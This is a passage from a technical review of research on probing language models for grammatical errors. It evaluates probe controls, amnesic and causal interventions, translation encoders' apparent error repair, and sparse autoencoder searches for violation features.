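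After the reversal, a probe relying on probability should do worse than chance, rather than fall to chance as they predicted. It would learn that probable sentences are bad, but the good sentences in the test set are usually more probable. In the models that Wang and colleagues tested, sentence probability had an AUC of about 0.6 on BLiMP. If scores follow a normal distribution, a probe relying on probability alone would label about 57% of BLiMP sentences correctly after ordinary training and 43% after the reversal, a drop of 14 points, which is large enough to notice.

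The largest drop in accuracy among the 25 models was 3.19 points, and in one model accuracy rose by 6.12 points. Strengthening the usual link changed accuracy only slightly, by between −2.61 and +1.53 points. Except in the smallest models, nearly every combination that had succeeded before the reversal still succeeded. This is good evidence that the probes do not simply measure the probability of the whole sentence.

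It doesn't rule out a narrower explanation, that the probes respond to how unexpected the wrong word is. Here is how such a probe could pass the test, with invented log probabilities:

| Training sentence | Whole sentence | Verb only |
|---|---|---|
| The ocelot near the cenotaphs yawns. | −45 | −3 |
| The man near the boys smile. | −25 | −8 |

The grammatical sentence is far less probable as a whole because its nouns are rare, but its verb is much more expected than the wrong verb in the other sentence. A probe that measures surprise at the verb would therefore learn the right labels from this reversed data and then label ordinary sentences correctly. Li and Kim ran the experiment only on the representation of the final punctuation mark, which may still contain a trace of how unexpected an earlier word was.

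To separate grammar from local surprise, a researcher would have to match the wrong words with correct words that are equally unexpected, such as "Cordelia" in "Cordelia went to the store". Marks and Tegmark ran a similar control for truth. Using text that was neither true nor false, they trained a probe to distinguish endings with the most likely next token from endings with the 100th most likely one. This probe did worse than chance on some sets of statements where truth and probability conflict, such as statements containing "not". For example, "France" is the most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false. A similar control for grammar would use likely and unlikely endings that are all grammatical. If a probe trained on these endings also detected agreement errors, surprise would be a serious alternative explanation for the grammar probe's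 results.

Researchers can also check whether the surprisal of individual words predicts the probe's mistakes, as *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* does for tree probes.

### Plausibility, truth and other properties

Acceptability depends on meaning as well as grammar, so a probe might respond to anything odd about a sentence. Li and Kim collected 26 datasets that contrast sentences by something other than grammaticality. Six contrast events that are probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, and 11 contrast true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark's work. The remaining nine contain grammatical sentences that people rated for properties such as how easy they are to imagine.

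Grammar probes succeeded on the non-grammar datasets in 11.2% of cases, and probes trained on those datasets succeeded on grammar in 11.5%, compared with an average of 55.9% when probes trained on one grammar dataset were tested on another. The small overlap is real, because the success criterion should exclude almost all chance results. It was concentrated in a few datasets and was strongest in GPT-2 Large. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference, as their probe was worse than sentence probability at recognising plausible sentences.

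A low transfer rate is informative only if the model represents the other property. Marks and Tegmark found the clearest representations of truth in larger models, and they used layers near the middle of the network. The final layer of a small model may have no truth direction for a grammar probe to pick up by mistake.

A second test avoids this problem by varying the plausibility of the grammar sentences themselves, and it gives the strongest evidence against the plausibility explanation. It uses SCaMP, another collection of minimal pairs, which has a plausible and an implausible version of each set. In the implausible version, both sentences in a pair combine words that do not fit together in meaning, like "The idea drinks" and "The idea drink". A probe that detects general oddness should do badly on these pairs, because both sentences are odd. Probes trained on plausible pairs lost only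 1.06 points on average when tested on implausible ones, and at most 4.34 in any model. About 90% of the successful combinations remained successful.

Li and Kim also tried to remove the other properties from the probe. If φ is the direction for, say, truth, the new direction is

θ′ = θ − (θ · φ / φ · φ) φ

which leaves no component of θ along φ. They removed either the average direction of all 26 datasets or the single direction most similar to θ. Neither made much difference except in small models. When they instead removed the average of 26 directions from other grammar probes, accuracy fell to chance.

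Removing a direction that hardly overlaps with θ was unlikely to have much effect. If the cosine between them is 0.2 (where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones), the subtraction shortens θ by only 2%. The other half of the experiment indicates that probes trained on different errors share a component and that their success depends on it. However, the experiment does not show that this component is grammaticality, because surprise at a wrong word could also be common to all of these errors.

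Earlier layers might separate grammar from meaning more cleanly. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) measured how much more surprising anomalous sentences were than normal ones at each layer of RoBERTa. For errors of grammar and word form, a difference appeared by layers 3 and 4, while most anomalies of meaning had little effect before layer 9. Violations of common sense made no difference at any layer. Autoregressive models may behave differently, but probing several layers would show whether their signal for grammar also appears in earlier layers than the one for meaning.

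### Other languages

A probe that relies on English words or English sentence templates should not work in Russian or Chinese. Li and Kim tested this in the five models with the strongest English results, using German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. Probes trained and tested within each language also worked, averaging 61.4% accuracy, compared with 66.6% in English.

In the two Llama models, probes trained on English worked almost as well on other languages as probes trained on those languages. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, the success rate dropped sharply, although some combinations still succeeded. The Llama results are hard to explain by particular words, and they suggest that at least some models represent errors in different languages in a similar way. They are weaker evidence against the explanation that the probe reads probability, because a sentence can be improbable or a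 word surprising in any language.

### How much the evidence supports

Together, the experiments make it unlikely that particular words, similar sentences or plausible meanings could fully explain the larger models' results. They also rule out the probability of the whole string as the main cue. Li and Kim accept that some sensitivity to general acceptability remains, and they describe the probe's signal as a mixture dominated by grammaticality.

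Their further conclusion is too strong. They write that, in models with consistently high scores, the representation of any expression "contains an abstract encoding of whether it is grammatical or not". Yet in the five strongest models, the 66.6% for English means the probe mislabels about one sentence in three. The 94% success rate is easy to misread because it counts the sets on which the probe beats the shuffled labels by five points, rather than the sentences it labels correctly.

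Part of the shortfall is due to the simple probe. If scores are normally distributed and the threshold is well placed, an accuracy of 66.6% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.73, at the low end of the 0.72 to 0.79 that Wang and colleagues obtained on BLiMP with logistic probes and a choice of layers. Still, in both studies the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap heavily. The results support the claim that many kinds of error share a direction, which is weaker than the claim that this direction reliably marks grammaticality.

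### Why GPT-2 fails in one study and partly succeeds in another

Davis and colleagues concluded in 2022 that GPT-2 does not encode the information needed to detect agreement errors, after probes trained on it barely beat the verb-only baseline. Li and Kim found that each of the four sizes of GPT-2, including the small one Davis and colleagues had tested, succeeded on at least 27 of BLiMP's 67 sets. In an earlier study, He and colleagues also found grammatical information in the largest GPT-2, but they trained and tested each probe on the same templates.

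| | Davis and colleagues | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1,936 essay or Wikipedia sentences with agreement errors | Usually 1,600 benchmark sentences or examples from linguistics, with various errors |
| Test data | Agreement only, mostly with a second noun | All of BLiMP, in which six of 67 sets test subject-verb agreement |
| Unit judged | Every word | The whole sentence, or the word where the error appears |
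| Token averages | Left in | Subtracted |
| Threshold | Error probability of 0.5, learned from text where 4% of words are wrong | Zero, after centring |
| Layers | All 12 | Final layer only |
| Standard for success | F1 above the verb-only baseline | Accuracy five points above shuffled labels |

The two results may not conflict, because all 27 successes could be on errors other than subject-verb agreement. GPT-2 could represent those errors well and still represent agreement errors poorly.

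The standards for success are also very different. A probe that correctly labels 56% of the correct verbs and 56% of the wrong ones would succeed by Li and Kim's criterion. It would fail by the standard of the 2022 study because its F1 would be below the verb-only baseline, at 0.56 against 0.67 in one-verb sentences and 0.39 against 0.40 in two-verb sentences.

The same calculation can convert F1 to accuracy. If a probe correctly labels the same share *a* of correct verbs and of wrong verbs, its F1 in two-verb sentences is *a* / (2 − *a*). GPT-2's best F1 in 2022 was 0.48, which would correspond to an accuracy of 65%, close to the 66.6% that the strongest models achieved in the 2026 study. The same performance could therefore look like a failure in one paper and a success in the other, although GPT-2's probe may not have been equally accurate on correct and wrong verbs.

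The threshold could have lowered the 2022 scores further, because wrong verbs were much rarer in the training text than in the test sentences. Li and Kim centred their data and used a threshold of zero. If they computed the token averages from the test sentences, half of which are grammatical, centring would also have adjusted the threshold to suit each test set.

Subtracting token averages may also have helped GPT-2 by removing differences between verbs' average scores. Suppose an error raises a verb's score by 1, but the average score is −2 for "smiles" and 2 for "are". No single threshold can detect errors in both verbs until the averages are subtracted. A logistic probe can learn to ignore such differences if it has enough examples, but most verbs in the 2022 test were rare in the Wikipedia training data. The check on unseen verbs doesn't show whether this affected GPT-2, because Davis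 and colleagues ran it only for BERT.

The unit judged seems less important, because Li and Kim also found a signal at the wrong word itself in every model, at least when they counted all 40 annotated sets together. The unit would matter if GPT-2's activations reflected an error only after the verb, since a probe on the full stop would then detect the error and a probe on the verb would not. Li and Kim's choice of layer makes the conflict harder to explain, since they used the final layer, where the 2022 probes for GPT-2 had some of their lowest scores.

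A single experiment could distinguish between these explanations. It would use GPT-2 small and the 2022 agreement sentences, start with the original probe, and change one thing at a time. The score should be the AUC over verbs, computed separately for each construction.

- If the original probe already has a high AUC, the 2022 failure was mainly a matter of the threshold and the use of F1.
- If the AUC rises only after subtracting token averages, differences between verbs had hidden the signal.
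- If it rises only after training on LI-Adger or other benchmark sentences, the essays and Wikipedia edits were poor training data for this model.
- If only a probe on the full stop succeeds, GPT-2 represents the error after the verb and not at it.

For the full stop, the AUC has to compare whole sentences instead of verbs. One version of the benchmark training sentences should exclude agreement errors and another should include them, to show whether GPT-2 represents agreement errors the same way as other errors. If the AUC stays near 0.5 under every condition, including combinations of these changes, the 2022 conclusion would stand for linear probes of agreement, and GPT-2's successes on BLiMP would have to come from other kinds of error.

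## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

Researchers train a GED probe after the language model is finished, without using the model's predictions. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between the probe and the model a main limitation of probing. A good score shows that the representation of "smile" differs according to whether "smile" is correct, but that difference may have no effect on the model's predictions.

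### Information that a network does not need

Networks often keep information that their task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some of the networks learned only from pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help them choose an answer. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78–83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This was within about two percentage points of its accuracy on networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

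Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the vectors started as random values, the probe's accuracy on the past-tense networks fell to 61–63%, still above chance. Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could tell whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance, though less accurately when the network had fewer units.

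None of these networks was a language model, and it is harder to call any property useless to a language model, because almost anything about a text may help predict a later word. Researchers therefore test use directly, by intervening. They choose a behaviour that should depend on the information, remove or change that information in the hidden states, run the rest of the model and measure how the output changes. *Under the Hood*, for example, used a probe for the subject's number to adjust an LSTM's hidden states. According to Belinkov, this had little effect on word prediction in general but improved it on sentences designed to test agreement, so the probe had found something the network used.

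### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property by using the probe's own weights. If *θ* is the probe's list of weights and *h* is a representation, the new representation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*θ* · *h* / ‖*θ*‖²) *θ*

The original probe can no longer detect the property in *h*′, but a new probe may find it in another direction. The researcher therefore trains a second probe on the new representations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

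Elazar and colleagues applied this removal method to BERT's final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word at each position. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time when the word was visible in the input.

| Property | Directions removed, out of 768 | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
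|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 94% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe found the starts of phrases fairly well (always guessing the more common label would score 59%), yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's word prediction. When the researchers hid the words, removing it lowered BERT's score by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random removal. The information therefore mattered little, if at all, at the final layer, though BERT may have used it in earlier layers. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property hurt word prediction.

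The last row shows the method's main weakness. Removing 738 of 768 directions destroys almost all the information in the representation, so the collapse in word prediction is only weak evidence that the model uses grammatical roles. To check for such damage, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct value of the removed property as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical roles, so the procedure had also removed other information.

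Newer methods remove a property more precisely. Mean projection removes only the directions that separate the class averages, and LEACE erases the property while changing the representations as little as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that both did better than the original procedure on the two controls. In two of the paper's three cases, removing random directions did more harm than the original procedure. Neither newer method had this problem.

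Even a precise erasure method removes information that is correlated with the label. If a GED probe responds partly to how unexpected a verb is, erasing its direction also erases some information about unexpectedness. A change in the model's output could then come from losing that information or from losing information about grammatical errors.

### When a noun's number reaches the verb

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied amnesic probing to agreement in BERT. They hid the verb in Wikipedia sentences and checked whether BERT preferred the correct form, such as "goes" over "go" in "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies". They then removed number information at one layer at a time, from either the subject or the position of the hidden verb.

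Removing the subject's number lowered accuracy only up to layer 8, while removing number at the verb's position lowered it only after layer 9. The simplest explanation is that the subject's number has spread to other positions by layer 8, and BERT's choice then depends on the copy at the verb. Lasri and colleagues place the transfer between layers 3 and 8 but say they cannot tell exactly which layers carry it out.

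A probe alone would have been misleading about the middle layers. By about layer 7, it could read number almost perfectly from the verb's position, but removing the information there did not hurt the model's performance, presumably because later layers could collect it again from other words. An intervention that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the information, since there may be another copy.

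Much of the information about the subject's number evidently reaches the verb's position through the words in between. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb's position from attending to the subject, accuracy fell by only about 10 points. When they stopped every word from attending to the subject, it fell by up to 40. Blocking attention in a single layer made almost no difference.

They also found that BERT encodes number along different directions in nouns and verbs. Erasing the noun directions from the hidden verb had almost no effect, and neither did erasing the verb directions from the subject. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together could therefore detect number in both without identifying the directions BERT uses at a given word. The timing of the transfer fits the late rise in BERT's scores on Davis and colleagues' agreement probes, but those probes examined a visible verb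 that could be wrong, whereas this experiment hid the verb.

### Directions that change a model's choice of verb

Another kind of intervention swaps information between two sentences. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, used pairs of grammatical openings such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". They ran both through a Pythia model (an autoregressive family in many sizes) and replaced part of one hidden state with the corresponding part of the other:

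*h*′ = *h*₁ + ((*h*₂ − *h*₁) · *a*) *a*

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the hidden states at the same place in the two openings, and *a* is a direction of length 1. If *a* carries the number that the model uses, the model should now continue the singular opening with "are". The effect is the change in the log odds of the two verbs:

effect = log [P′(are) / P′(is)] − log [P(are) / P(is)]

where P′ is the probability after the swap. Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing *a*. The table gives the results for five of them in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, averaged over 29 tasks, which include several kinds of agreement and words like "any".

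| How the direction was chosen | Effect | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to change the output | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With natural logarithms, an effect of 3.42 multiplies the odds of the other continuation by about 31. Probes for features like grammatical number can therefore find directions that affect what the model predicts next.

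The method in the first row, distributed alignment search, searches for whatever direction best produces the desired output. This makes it so flexible that it had effects even in a model that had not been trained. For the control, Arora and colleagues replaced the correct continuations with irrelevant words, "dog" and "give", and subtracted the effect on those. The probe then came out ahead. (Its figure goes up because the swap sometimes moved the irrelevant words in the opposite direction.)

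The direction found by linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to build a classifier, hardly changed the output. A direction that separates two classes well can be a poor one for turning one class into the other. In the earlier example, the representation is (*g* + *f*, *f*), where *g* is the feature of interest and *f* depends on the topic. The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Swapping along that direction turns (−1, 0) into (0, −1), when the correct result is (1, 0). The first number moves only half as far as it should, and the second changes although the topic has not. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows that, in general, the best classifier's weights are the difference between the class averages multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix, whereas the classes themselves differ along that difference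 without the multiplication.

Adding the difference between averages to the hidden states doesn't always work either. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions a Llama model follows. This difference separated the cases best, but adding it scored only 0.156 on the paper's measure of success and caused refusals and repetition. An average of four other probes scored 0.530. Researchers have to test how each direction affects the output, whatever kind of probe it came from.

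### From number to errors

These experiments concern the subject's number, which a model needs to choose the verb's form. An error signal is harder to test in an autoregressive model because it arises only when the model processes "smile", after it has already assigned that word its probability. The direction a GED probe finds could therefore have no effect on the choice between "smile" and "smiles" and still affect later predictions.

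In a masked model such as BERT, a researcher could leave "smile" visible and measure whether the model assigns a higher probability to "smiles" at that position. If BERT uses the error signal to favor "smiles" over the visible word, erasing the probe's direction should shrink the difference in probability. Davis and colleagues did not run this kind of intervention.

Translation models have a more natural output to measure, since they have to translate a sentence sensibly even when it contains a mistake. Issam and colleagues applied their GED probes for articles, prepositions and noun number to OPUS-MT, M2M100, MBART and NLLB, translating from English into four languages and from French into Spanish. They hypothesised that the encoder, which processes the source sentence, first detects the wrong word and then corrects it by moving its representation towards that of the correct word.

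They compared each original model with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on correct sentences and one on sentences with errors. Fine-tuning changed only the encoder. The table shows how much a single error lowered NLLB's English-to-Spanish score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. The model scores about 78 on this measure.

| Version of NLLB | Article | Noun number | Preposition |
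|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuned on correct sentences | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned on sentences with errors | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Training on errors made the model almost immune to wrong articles and nouns, and much less sensitive to wrong prepositions. The other three models showed the same pattern.

In all versions of the models, the GED probes' scores rose through roughly the first half of the encoder. They then generally levelled off in the original models and those trained on correct sentences, but fell in those trained on errors. Since the models trained on errors handled them best, the fall more plausibly reflects correction of the errors than a failure to detect them. If the encoder has turned the representation of "reports" into that of "report", a probe has no mismatch left to find.

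### How far the evidence for repair goes

Issam and colleagues looked for repair more directly by measuring the distance between the representation of each wrong word and that of the correct word it had replaced. The distance generally shrank from layer to layer, and in the models trained on errors it usually came close to zero. An exception was wrong prepositions in the other models, where the distance fell at first but grew again in the deeper layers.

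A shrinking distance between the representations of the wrong word and the correct one is not enough to show that the model repairs the error. Issam and colleagues point out that the two words stand in the same sentence and usually do the same job, so their representations should grow more alike as the encoder mixes in context. Their distance measure, one minus the centred kernel alignment, also subtracts the average of each set of representations before comparing them. If an error added the same vector to every wrong word, the distance would be zero, but a linear probe could still detect every error. The fall in the probe score is therefore an important part of the evidence for repair, and only the models trained on errors show it clearly.

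The evidence that those models repair errors is fairly good. The probe score falls, the distance nearly vanishes and the translations improve. Their training also rewarded repair, since they had to produce the correct translation from a faulty sentence. But the encoder could achieve the same results by discarding the distinction between the wrong word and the right one. For example, "a" and "the" might end up at the same neutral point. One test would be to train a probe to distinguish singular from plural on correct nouns, then apply it to the deep representations of wrong ones. Where "reports" has replaced "report", the probe should classify the noun as singular if the encoder has repaired the error, and favor neither singular nor plural if the encoder has discarded the distinction.

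The final part of the study examines attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that carry information between words. Issam and colleagues masked one head at a time and measured how far this left the wrong word from its correct form. They call the heads whose masking left it furthest away "robustness heads". These heads attended to words that would help correct the error. For wrong noun number, they attended to adjectives and determiners, with more weight on determiners in French, where articles show number. For wrong prepositions, they attended mainly to verbs, nouns and determiners.

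Training on errors changed these attention patterns only slightly. In M2M100, for instance, average attention to French adjectives for noun-number errors rose from 0.030 to 0.035. Training more clearly changed which heads had the most influence on a wrong word. After training, these were more often robustness heads, especially in deep layers. But the researchers measured how masking affected the representations, not the translations. The results therefore show which heads bring the two representations together, but not whether the decoder needs those heads to do so.

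The evidence that the original models detect errors is much stronger than the evidence that they repair them, because the probe can usually still find the error in the deepest layers. Issam and colleagues generalize too far when they conclude that translation encoders inherently detect errors and then correct them. Still, their results are a good reason not to treat a low score in a deep layer as proof that the model never detected the error. For example, RoBERTa's agreement scores also fall after layer 5, and Davis and colleagues did not test whether repair could be the cause.

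### Searching for features that respond to violations

*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) is the most direct search for an error signal that affects a model's output. It starts from Hu and colleagues' theory that a sentence's probability depends on its message and on whether the speaker gets the grammar right. If a model has an internal counterpart to that grammar variable, some part of the model should become active when a sentence breaks a rule and lower the sentence's probability.

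They looked for it with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that convert a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then reconstruct the hidden state from that list. Nearly all the features are zero for any given word. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable property, whereas a single number in the original hidden state usually mixes several.

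Hardy and Padó used existing autoencoders for GPT-2 small, three Gemma 3 models and two Qwen3.5 models, at four layers of each. For every feature, they subtracted its average activity on BLiMP's grammatical sentences from its average activity on the ungrammatical ones. They took the features with the largest differences (15 in GPT-2), set them to zero and recomputed the log probability of each sentence. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random features. A phenomenon counted as a success only if one layer met three criteria:

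- Removing the features makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, and does so more than removing random features.
- The log probability of grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05 and no differently from the control.
- Removal favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones, again by more than the control.

The table gives the number of phenomena, out of 13, that met each criterion with statistical support.

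| Model | Wrong sentences gain | Correct sentences stay the same | Wrong sentences favoured | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 3, 270M | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Only one phenomenon, in one model, met all three criteria, and that result is doubtful. A more detailed set of GPT-2 results uses the layer that meets the most criteria for each phenomenon, yet no phenomenon meets all three. Hardy and Padó also found no features that all the phenomena consistently shared.

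In GPT-2, removing the 15 features that seemed to respond to subject-verb agreement errors raised the average log probability of wrong sentences by 0.26, whereas removing random features lowered it by 0.02. But removing the 15 features also raised the log probability of correct sentences by 0.23, nearly 90% as much. As is common, the features mostly lowered the probability of sentences in general, not just wrong ones.

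The third criterion is flawed, which affects some of the counts. It is described as comparing how much removal changes the two kinds of sentence, but the formula takes the gap between them after removal, which depends largely on the gap before. Agreement fails because correct sentences remain more probable by 0.12, although wrong sentences gained slightly more. Sentences with words like "ever" pass with a gap of 3.90 in favour of the wrong sentences, but about 3.82 of that was there before removal. If we compare the changes themselves, removal favoured the wrong sentences in 12 of GPT-2's 13 phenomena, all except islands. The features are thus associated with violations more consistently than the table suggests. The overall result would still be negative, because the features so often affect correct sentences too.

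### Why the search could have missed an error signal

Hardy and Padó offer three explanations. Their ranking method may not pick out the right features. The autoencoders may not have isolated the signal, which could have been absorbed into features that mainly represent something else. Or the signal may be spread over several layers, but they removed features from one layer at a time. They ruled out one simple explanation, that the 15 features included a good one whose effect the others obscured, because removing only the top feature still affected correct sentences in most cases.

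A fourth possible explanation is that these models process words from left to right, so removing a feature that responds to a wrong verb can change only the probabilities of later words. A model could therefore have a perfectly specific error detector that has little effect on a sentence's total probability, especially if the error comes near the end. Scoring only the words after the error would be a fairer test.

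The same problem complicates a positive result. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used a method from brain imaging to locate grammatical ability in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit is one entry in a layer's hidden state. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they selected the 1% of units whose values at the last token differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they repeated the selection on different sentences from the same set, 63–95% of the units were the same.

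Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on new minimal pairs by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma 3. The last token's hidden state comes too late to affect the probability of any word in the sentence. The loss of accuracy must therefore come from what the same units do at earlier words, where they may help the model predict the correct verb without detecting a wrong one.

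Kryvosheieva and colleagues also measured how many units different phenomena share. On average, two sets on subject-verb agreement shared 40% of their selected units. Sets on subject-verb agreement shared 23% with sets on other kinds of agreement, such as between "this" and "book", and 7% with sets on phenomena unrelated to agreement. Results were broadly similar in Russian and Chinese. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 sets, and the most widely shared unit was in the top 1% for 52. The researchers see this as evidence against general-purpose syntax units, though they acknowledge that looking only at the top units may miss information spread across more of them.

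### Which claims conflict

The results of the searches for features and units seem to contradict those of the linear probes. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim found that many kinds of error share a direction, and Wang and colleagues built a probe from damaged sentences that works on much of BLiMP. But Hardy and Padó found no features common to all phenomena, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no such units.

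Both sets of results can be true, because different kinds of error can share a direction without sharing any individual feature or unit. Suppose a model has three features, and three kinds of error produce the patterns (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), while correct sentences produce (0, 0, 0). No feature is active for all three errors, but a linear probe that adds the three numbers gets 2 for every error and 0 for every correct sentence. Wang and colleagues' probes also worked above chance on randomly chosen parts of the hidden states, which suggests that the signal is widely spread and that removing 15 features would leave it largely intact.

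The failure to find a selective effect on output is consistent with the probes' accuracy. Li and Kim chose models that already preferred grammatical sentences in behavioural tests, but they did not test whether the probe's direction contributed to that preference. They removed directions from the probe without changing the model. A by-product of word prediction could produce the same probe scores.

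Hardy and Padó's results conflict instead with the stronger claim that these models have a separate component for grammaticality, which lowers the probability of ungrammatical sentences and leaves others alone. The probes never tested that claim. The results count against it at least for components made up of a few features in one layer. They are weaker evidence against a signal spread across many features or layers, or one that affects only what the model does after an error.

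Testing the shared direction itself would be more decisive. Researchers could erase a successful grammaticality probe's direction from the model's activations, starting at the wrong verb, and measure how the model continues the text. As controls, they could erase random directions and a direction for surprising but correct words. They could also ask the model to correct the sentence, since correction requires information about the error. This test would need models trained to follow instructions, but Wang and colleagues excluded such models because that training changes their word probabilities.
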